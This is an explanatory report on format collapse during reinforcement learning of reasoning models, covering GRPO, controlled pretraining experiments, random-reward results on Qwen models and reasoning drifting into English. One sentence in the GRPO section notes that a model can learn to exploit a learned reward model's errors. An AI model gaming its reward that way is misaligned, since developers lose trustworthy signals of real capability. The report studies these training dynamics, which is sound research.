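# Mode collapse in the reinforcement learning of reasoning models, and reward reweighting to keep rare output formats

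## How group-based reinforcement learning works, and what an output format is

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few kinds of response although other kinds would do equally well. In language models trained to reason, it often means a single style of answering. Before reinforcement learning, such a model might answer a mathematics question with a bare number, a few lines of working, a short program or several pages of deliberation. Afterwards it answers more accurately, but nearly always in one of those styles. During reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring ones more probable. One remedy for mode collapse, reward reweighting, multiplies each response's score by a factor that is larger for rarer styles.

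A format is a recognisable style of response. To find 17 × 24, a model can give a direct answer of 408, write a short chain of thought that adds 340 and 68 in one line, write code in the form of a one-line program that outputs 408, or write a long chain of thought that works through the product at length and checks it by another route. Some models can also switch between thinking and non-thinking responses, which count as two formats. The responses in one format form a mode, which is a cluster of outputs that holds a share of the model's probability. The responses that reach one particular correct solution also form a mode. Format collapse is mode collapse in which the modes are formats.

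### Policies, rewards and gradients

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes this as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

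where x is the prompt, y the response, y with the subscript "<l" the part of the response that already exists, and θ the model's parameters. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions is a policy, so π is a policy whose actions are tokens. A format's share, the fraction of responses that use it, is on average the sum of the probabilities of all responses in that format. These probabilities add up to one across all possible responses, so no format can gain share unless another loses it.

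Training then needs a number for each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this number comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Responses to mathematics and programming problems can be scored more simply. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function compares the final answer with the known one for a mathematics problem and runs tests for a programming problem. The same rule also applies to models that take images. In *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), the model puts its reasoning between markers and its prediction in a box, and a program checks the prediction against the true answer.

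*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classes this as an outcome-level reward, in which the last token receives the score of the whole response and every other token receives zero. The score doesn't depend on how the response reached its answer, so the direct answer, the working, the program and the long deliberation each receive 1 because they all end in 408.

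Policy-gradient methods turn scores into updates. To raise the expected reward J, they follow the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The method samples a response, finds the change in the parameters that would make that response more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. The samples come from the model itself, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and the method learns only from these samples. A format that never appears in them gets no direct reinforcement, however high its reward would have been.

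With rewards of 0 and 1, the bare formula can only push the probability of sampled responses up. Subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward on that question, gives below-average responses a negative weight without changing the average direction of the update. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

### GRPO step by step

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, estimates the baseline with a second network of about the same size as the model, which costs a great deal of memory. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that network. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from a group of responses to the same question:

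1. Sample G responses from the current model.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of that response.
4. Assign this advantage to every token of the response, and update the parameters.

In a group of eight responses with six correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. The advantages sum to zero over the group. If a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct response gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so a rare success on a hard question gets a much larger advantage than one success among many.

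| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight samples are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. For this reason, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, kept only training problems on which the starting model got between one and seven of eight samples right. Filtering once does not remove such groups permanently, because the model improves during training. In a run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the share of problems with seven or eight correct samples out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%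 over twenty passes through the data.

Doubling every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, because they are divided by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them either. Only the relative differences between rewards in the group affect the advantages, so a factor meant to favour a rare format has to vary across the group's responses.

The update itself has two safeguards, clipping and the KL penalty. For each token, GRPO maximises

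$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and averages this over the tokens of each response and then over the group. Here A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the sample. Clipping matters when developers take several update steps on one batch of samples. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Once the token has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, the clipped term is constant and the incentive to raise it further disappears. With a negative advantage the same happens once the token has become 20% less likely. Clipping thus limits how far a single batch can move the model, though many batches in succession can still move it a long way.

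The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting, over the whole of training, away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Shao and colleagues estimate the divergence for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It is about 0.31 if the current model has halved the token's probability and about 0.19 if it has doubled it.

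In Shao and colleagues' run, G was 64, β was 0.04, and the model took one update step after each round of sampling. A learned reward model scored the outputs. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 later combined GRPO with rule-based rewards and avoided neural reward models in the reasoning stage, because a model can learn to exploit their errors.

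The evidence is weak that a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from the old model, preserves the old model's variety. Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001 to a GRPO run and found about the same single-attempt accuracy as without it, but a much lower chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts. Several later experiments omit the penalty.

### Cold start

Reinforcement learning works only on responses the model samples, so a format needs some probability before training begins. Developers often supply it with a cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The best-known case is described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor,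 the developers first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage serves two purposes, "format initialization" and stability, and describes training without it as unstable and prone to degenerate output. The developers' own account of R1-Zero does not support so harsh a judgment. Format initialization is the more important purpose for work on several formats, because a cold start can teach one model to produce direct answers, code and long reasoning in proportions the developer chooses.

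Many training recipes include a "format reward", which checks only that the reasoning sits between the right markers. In this report, a format is a style of answering, so a model can receive the format reward for every response even after losing all but one of its formats.

### Three levels of variety

Two responses can differ in wording, in format or strategy, and in final answer. Training can reduce variety at one of these levels without affecting another.

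Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that outputs can become more varied in wording but more similar in meaning, which a count of distinct phrases alone would record as an increase in diversity. They followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages and drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. One measure counted distinct word sequences, and another measured the distance between outputs in meaning. On story-writing prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

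A model's output format can also change without much change in the variety of its final answers. Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning models skip their chain of thought by inserting an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on the geometry part of MATH, but this barely restored the variety that training had removed from the final answers. The experiment measured only the text after the reasoning, so it does not show how varied the reasoning itself was.

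Less variety in final answers can be what the developer wants. A GSM8K problem has one right answer, so a model that improves will produce fewer different answers. Rath and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO, and the number of distinct answers in 32 samples per problem fell by 1.3. They also tested fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct responses, and most of the gap in distinct answers between the two methods came from GRPO's higher accuracy. Among correct responses alone, GRPO's were still about 15% less varied, measured by distinct three-word sequences, and the difference remained after controlling for length. This is better evidence of a real loss, although it measures variety in wording and doesn't show whether the solutions used different strategies.

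Models can also lose variety during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. In Olmo 3's reasoning line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety in meaning, and reinforcement learning then restored 4 percentage points. Models that went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss to the fine-tuning data, which came from only two teacher models. A fair test of reinforcement learning therefore has to measure variety at the start of that stage.

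### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

The usual measure of what a model can still do after training is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response to a problem is correct with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice evaluators draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct out of eight, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

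Pass@1 is the average of p across problems, so large gains on some problems can hide losses on others. Pass@k for large k depends almost entirely on how many problems have a p that is not close to zero. For example, if a model solves the two problems in a benchmark with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, its pass@1 is 0.275 and its pass@64 is about 0.98. If training changes those probabilities to 0.9 and 0, pass@1 rises to 0.45 but pass@64 falls to 0.5.

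Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. After reinforcement learning, more problems had an accuracy near 1, fewer had a low accuracy such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had an accuracy of exactly 0. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters beat its reinforcement-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues found that between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but that drop amounts to one problem in thirty and is weak evidence on its own.

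Researchers disagree about what the decline means. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Chen and colleagues object that the metric is biased against reinforcement learning. A problem with one success in eight samples already has an estimated pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on it can only sharpen the distribution without raising the score. They followed problems that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved, so the total fell despite real gains.

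Rath and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of pass@k for studying formats, which is that it depends only on p. A model that uses only long chains of thought and is right 60% of the time has the same pass@k as one that uses four formats and is right 60% of the time. In their experiment, GRPO and the fine-tuning alternative changed variety in opposite directions, but their pass@32 scores were 0.969 and 0.972. Format collapse lowers pass@k only if the lost format was the one that solved certain problems, so in other cases one has to count the formats to detect it.

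### Earlier findings, and the case for minority formats

Loss of variety was known before reasoning models existed. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared summarisation models before and after training on human preferences, using 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Preference training made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning, though not in their logical relations. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues took as evidence of mode collapse. Raising the KL penalty reduced variety further. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an undated workshop paper, separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

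Losing the other formats is a problem because the surviving one is seldom the best for every question. Long reasoning uses more tokens, and some requests do not need it. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the chain of thought, quality on the open-ended instructions of the Alpaca benchmark did not change, but accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval fell by 32%. A model that can still answer directly can serve the easy requests much more cheaply. Repeated sampling is also worthwhile only if the samples vary, because a second attempt that follows the same steps as the first tends to fail in the same place.

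On some questions, the method a model uses most is the weaker one. Before any reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues' model scored 46.8% on MATH when it reasoned in text and 57.4% when it could also write and run programs. On GSM8K, which is easier, the scores were almost equal, at 82.9% and 83.7%. Training on easy problems like these would have done little to favour programs, and a model that stopped using them as a result would have done worse on MATH.

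## Models trained from scratch on known data: one format takes over

Few developers disclose their pretraining data, so when one format takes over during reinforcement learning, outside researchers cannot tell how familiar the model already was with that format or the others. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own small models on open data sets whose formats a program can tell apart. Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems then moved nearly all responses into one format. The dominant format depended on the pretraining mix and model size, and it was not always the most accurate format or the most common one at the start.

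### The models and their formats

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all were trained on two collections of mathematical documents and one or more of three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each with a solution that GPT-3.5 wrote as a Python function. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, and its solutions, generated by the open model Mixtral-8x7B, contain Python code between special tags. OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems with prose solutions from Llama 3.1 405B. Zhao and colleagues varied the proportions of the data by repeating a data set several times in the mix.

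A program classified each response by looking for the function name that TinyGSM always uses or for OpenMathInstruct1's tags. It counted everything else as prose, so the prose category may include some garbled output. For code answers, the evaluation ran the code and compared its result with the known answer.

Training used questions from GSM8K, with eight responses per question and a verifiable reward. Most runs used PPO, and others used GRPO or expert iteration. Expert iteration samples 64 responses per question, keeps the distinct correct ones, and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on them. The fine-tuned model then generates the responses for the next round.

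### Convergence within one epoch

One 150-million-parameter model had all three problem sets in its training mix. Almost all its responses became TinyGSM code within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), which is also when accuracy rose fastest. When a format gains share, it makes up more of the next batch of samples, so an early lead can grow.

Majority@64, the fraction of questions on which the most frequent of 64 answers is correct, rose by about 5 points over training, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. Agreement among the samples helps a majority vote but hurts pass@64.

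With the KL coefficient raised from the default 0.001 to 0.01, the same model still moved mostly to TinyGSM code but kept some prose answers. Its pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 stayed level. With no penalty, the 150-million-parameter models behaved much as they did at 0.001, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a penalty of that size did little for variety. The prose answers may have helped pass@64 by solving some questions that the code answers missed, but a stronger penalty also preserves variety within each format, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

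The benefit also depended on the algorithm. Under GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM code even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because their GRPO code puts the penalty in the loss, while their PPO code subtracts it from the reward. GRPO was also less stable in general. In one run, prose seemed about to take over when the model abruptly switched to TinyGSM code, and accuracy dropped before it recovered.

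Expert iteration produced only a mild drift towards one format, but it also improved the models less than PPO did. Starting from a model trained on eight passes over TinyGSM, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slower drift to restarting from the original model in every round.

Outputs can keep narrowing after only one format remains. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM still improved under PPO, and its programs became more alike in small conventions. For instance, it settled on one kind of quotation mark around the comment that restates the question.

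### Similar starts, opposite winners

Two runs show most clearly that the outcome is hard to predict from the starting model. Both began from 150-million-parameter models trained on one pass through TinyGSM. The 4× model was also trained on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, and the 8× model on eight.

Before reinforcement learning, the 4× model answered in OpenMathInstruct1 code 62% of the time and in TinyGSM code 28%. It switched to TinyGSM code within the first epoch, so the most common initial format does not always take over.

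The 8× model started with similar shares but moved almost entirely to OpenMathInstruct1 code, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. The most accurate format therefore does not always take over. This model ended less accurate than the 4× model, and its accuracy declined further near the end of training.

Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation. With a TinyGSM share of 28% on every question, eight responses would include no TinyGSM code only about 7% of the time (0.72⁸), so the better format was available for reinforcement on most questions. Under GRPO, these two models also ended in opposite formats, and the 8× model's accuracy collapsed and did not recover.

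The known difference between the models is the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in their pretraining data. The 4× model was trained on about 7.2 million of its examples and the 8× model on about 14.4 million, while both were trained on 12.3 million from TinyGSM. The extra examples must have changed something that the starting shares and accuracies do not capture, possibly how readily each format's answers improve with further training. Zhao and colleagues class the 8× run as a failure of reinforcement learning but do not identify its cause.

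A format's disappearance is therefore not evidence that it was worse. Measuring each format's share and accuracy beforehand is useful, but it does not guarantee a correct forecast of which format will take over.

### Larger models end in other formats

Zhao and colleagues repeated three of the mixes with 1-billion-parameter models. In each case, PPO converged on a different format than it had with the smaller model.

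| Problem sets in pretraining | Format after PPO, 150 million parameters | Format after PPO, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Prose |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Prose |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 code | – |

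Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model is better able to answer correctly in prose, whereas a small one relies on simple and predictable code. That fits the final scores, since the larger models ended up more accurate, but it fits the starting point less well. In the 1-billion-parameter model with all three problem sets, prose had the smallest share before training and was less accurate than TinyGSM code, yet prose took over. TinyGSM code also started out more accurate in the larger model with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2. Zhao and colleagues say that the format with the highest initial accuracy typically wins, but this describes their small models much better than their large ones.

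The surviving format may matter more on harder problems. After PPO on only GSM8K questions, the 1-billion-parameter models trained on mixes that included OpenMathInstruct2 scored about 44% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The model trained on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 scored 12.6%, and the one trained on TinyGSM alone scored 9.6%. But most of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, and the training problem sets differ in content as well as format, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the prose format.

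Pretraining on several formats can help even if the model ends up using only one. On GSM8K, the larger model pretrained on both TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 ended with a higher score than a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone and one pretrained only on prose solutions.

### When training routes problems to different strategies

Reinforcement learning can leave a model with more than one strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model two strategies and found that it learned through training to use each one on the problems that strategy suited.

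Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and abstract symbols represent the numbers. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations. For example, starting from 5, adding 3 and multiplying by 4 gives 32, which is 10 modulo 11. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result, 10, and asks for the starting number. Forward reasoning goes through the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation but requires an equation with an unknown for inversion. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first. This makes inversion easy, but it is an awkward way to solve an evaluation problem.

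The cold start trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five operations. One version learned only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third learned both, with the strategy for each example picked at random. All three solved about 80% of problems of this length. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then applied GRPO on problems with six to nine operations.

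On these longer problems, the mixed model rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, while the forward-only model went from 57.0% to 58.3% and the backward-only model from 24.5% to 50.8%. The forward-only model stayed near 11% on inversion problems. The mixed model learned to sort problems by strategy in about 40 training steps, and this accounted for most of its improvement. Its execution of each strategy improved more slowly.

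Krishnamurthy and colleagues also raised the proportion of evaluation problems in the training data from 50% to 75% and to 90%, and the share of forward reasoning closely matched it. At 90%, the overall shares might look like collapse because one strategy dominated, but the model still used backward reasoning where it was needed. A test for format collapse should therefore count formats separately for each type of problem.

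Several differences in the set-up could explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw routing and Zhao and colleagues saw convergence:

- The arithmetic task has two visibly different problem types, and each strategy is far better on one of them. GSM8K has no comparable known division between problems for code and problems for prose.
- The cold start gave both strategies equal weight on both problem types. The pretraining mixes in *Echo Chamber* gave the formats unequal weight.
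- The KL coefficient was 0.05, which is 50 times the default in *Echo Chamber*.

The first difference is probably the most important, because a model that used one strategy everywhere would lose a lot of reward on half of the problems. Even then, routing is not guaranteed. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold and kept the other settings fixed, the mixed model's final reward fell from 97% to 54%, about the level of the single-strategy models. The model may have lost one strategy, but the reward alone cannot confirm this. Doubling the KL coefficient at the same high learning rate brought the reward back to 96%.

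Other controlled studies suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than amplify what pretraining supplied. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models from scratch. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard puzzles, it also made correct moves that had been nearly absent more likely, and it reinforced some wrong moves.

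Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on single-step rules for rewriting strings of symbols. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the response limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. During GRPO training, the model gradually developed valid shortcuts that combined several rules in one step, and these became more common than single-step rewriting after about 12,500 iterations.

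In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) reconciles such results by considering what the model can do before reinforcement learning. If it can already produce complete solutions, reinforcement learning mainly amplifies them. If it has only the component skills, it may learn to combine them, provided that some of its samples contain complete solutions. The *Echo Chamber* models belong to the first case, since their pretraining data contained complete solutions in every format.

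### Code-style reasoning in Qwen models

Similar shifts occur in public models, but their pretraining data are unknown, so researchers can only compare formats before and after training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. On MATH-500, 65% of its responses contained Python code. The model could not run this code, so it wrote down the output it predicted. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it.

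Shao, Li and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on several rewards, including a coin flip that gave each response 1 or 0 whatever its content. The random reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. It also raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. A reward for merely putting an answer in a box raised that share to 93% after 150 steps. When correct answers were rewarded, the share rose sharply and then fell to 47% at step 150 as the model's prose answers improved, which left a more even mix of formats than the uninformative rewards did.

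The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of responses, but was less accurate with code (39.9%) than with prose (61.5%), and correct rewards moved it towards prose. The model may have used code on different questions from those it answered in prose, so a prompting experiment is better evidence. When Shao, Li and colleagues made every response begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose by 15.0 points and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 19.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that correct rewards reduced Qwen2.5-7B's use of code on logic puzzles, while random rewards and rewards for layout had no significant effect.

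The switch to code explains only part of the accuracy gains. Shao, Li and colleagues tested rewards that also required responses to contain no Python. With this requirement, the reward for a boxed answer no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a reward for matching particular wrong answers helped on MATH-500 as much as before.

### The dispute over random rewards

One format can grow even when the reward is random and favours none. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits the change in a token's probability to a percentage of its current value, so common behaviour can gain more in absolute terms. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. In their runs without clipping, code did not increase in the same way over 650 steps, though results varied between random seeds.

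Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the accuracy gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. But they found that clipping narrows the model's outputs. Under random rewards, entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

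Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. This is strong evidence of contamination, but the new problems were long calculations rather than competition mathematics, so they differed from MATH-500 in more than being new.

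Chen, Li and colleagues reply that random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and they argue that strong models benefit more than weak ones. But they also report that this model's base and teacher both showed contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation. Their better evidence is that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more simply that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt.

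More recent work supports the importance of the model's training history but doesn't settle the mechanism. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 the same stored responses and the same random rewards, and the checkpoint trained on 5 billion more tokens improved more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, concludes that the question is still open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The accuracy gains on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. The growth of code under random rewards is a separate observation, consistent with any of these explanations.

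### Reasoning that drifts into English

The language of a chain of thought can also serve as a format. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), first titled *Cross-lingual Collapse*, reports on three small models trained with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into five languages. The reward checked only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of words in the reasoning that were still in the language of the question after training.

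| Language of the question | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Japanese | 2.3 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 14.3 | 82.4 | 94.3 |
| Thai | 1.4 | 84.1 | 8.3 |
| Ukrainian | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.3 |

OLMo 2, whose pretraining was mostly English, switched to English in every case. The other two models had more multilingual training, and each switched in only one language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* relates the severity of the drift to how much text exists in each language. That fits the stability of Chinese and Japanese, but it doesn't explain why Llama switched in Ukrainian and kept Thai while Qwen did the reverse. As with the formats in *Echo Chamber*, the result depends on the model.

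Harder training problems can trigger the switch. After 2,000 steps of training on Korean GSM8K alone, 94.0% of the words in Qwen2.5 1.5B's GSM8K responses were still Korean. With harder problems added to the training data, the share was only 14.5%, and accuracy on the Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7%, up from 27.1%. The proposed explanation is that English reasoning succeeds more often on hard problems, so English responses earn positive advantages and become more common. Unlike in the 8× run, the format that takes over here is the more accurate one, but the switch is a problem for users who need to read or check the reasoning in their own language.

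The switch to English improved accuracy more on the harder test. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K rose from 53.8% to 70.9% as its reasoning moved into English. When the sampling temperature during training was 0.8 instead of 1.0, the reasoning stayed 81.2% Ukrainian and accuracy still reached 65.6%, so about two thirds of the gain did not require English. On the harder Ukrainian MATH-500, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 47.6% with the switch but only to 37.4% without it. Lower temperature probably prevents the switch because the model samples fewer English responses, so they receive less reinforcement.

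A reward for staying in the language of the question also kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved less. After training on four languages at once, 79.6% of the words on GSM8K were still Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 63.5%. Training on just Ukrainian and Korean did not prevent the switch at all.

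## Small controlled models: why the leading format grows

The *Echo Chamber* runs showed that one format can become dominant even when another is more accurate, but a language model has too many possible responses to trace every step of this process. Several research groups have therefore studied policies that choose among a few outcomes, where they can calculate or record every probability. In these small models, an already common outcome tends to receive larger updates, which make it more common still. The strength of this effect depends on the errors the model still makes, the type of update, and any penalty for moving away from the reference model.

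### Common outcomes get larger updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce training to one repeated choice among outcomes. An outcome can be a final answer, a solution or a format. The policy has one adjustable number for each outcome, its logit z, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

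If outcome i earns an average reward of r_i, the policy's expected reward r̄ is the sum of p_k r_k over all outcomes. Raising z_i moves probability to outcome i from all the others, and the expected reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i$$

where a_i is the advantage. The factor p_i appears because the policy learns from an outcome only as often as it samples it, and the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose cancels this factor by dividing the reward by p_i. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, each logit changes at the rate p_i a_i. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so

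$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

This can favour the less accurate of two formats. Suppose a model answers in code, in a long chain of thought or directly, with the shares and accuracies below. Its average accuracy is 0.56.

| Format | Share | Accuracy | Advantage | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.14 | +0.084 |
| Long chain of thought | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.24 | +0.024 |
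| Direct answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.36 | −0.108 |

The logit for code rises 3.5 times as fast as the logit for the long chain of thought, even though the long chain of thought is more accurate. The logit for code rises because direct answers are inaccurate enough to bring the average accuracy below that of code.

Under the equation, code's lead over the long chain of thought keeps growing, from 6 to 1 to about 11 to 1, by which time direct answers have fallen to about 4%. The lead then shrinks. With only two formats left, the log-ratio changes at the rate 2p₁p₂(r₁ − r₂), so the more accurate format, here the long chain of thought, always gains. But p₁p₂ is small when one format dominates, so the long chain of thought takes more than twice as long to catch up with code as it spent falling behind.

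Sinha and colleagues write that the initial values of share times advantage determine which outcome wins. In this example, those values determine only which format leads at first, because exact updates eventually favour the most accurate one. A run that stopped early would end with the less accurate format leading, and a run whose samples happened to miss the rarer format for a while might too. Either could have contributed to the result of the 8× run in *Echo Chamber*, where the less accurate code format took over.

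The probabilities of two outcomes can also diverge when their rewards are equal. If both have the same positive advantage a, their log-ratio changes at the rate a(p_i − p_j), so the more common one grows faster. For equally bad outcomes, the advantage is negative and the effect reverses, so the most common error declines fastest.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the equal-reward case on a small grid. A policy moves step by step to one of two end points that earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. Nearly all of GRPO's samples ended up at the end point with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that favours more random choices. GRPO had reached both end points early in training, so a failure to discover the other one cannot explain the result.

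### From uneven samples to a lost outcome

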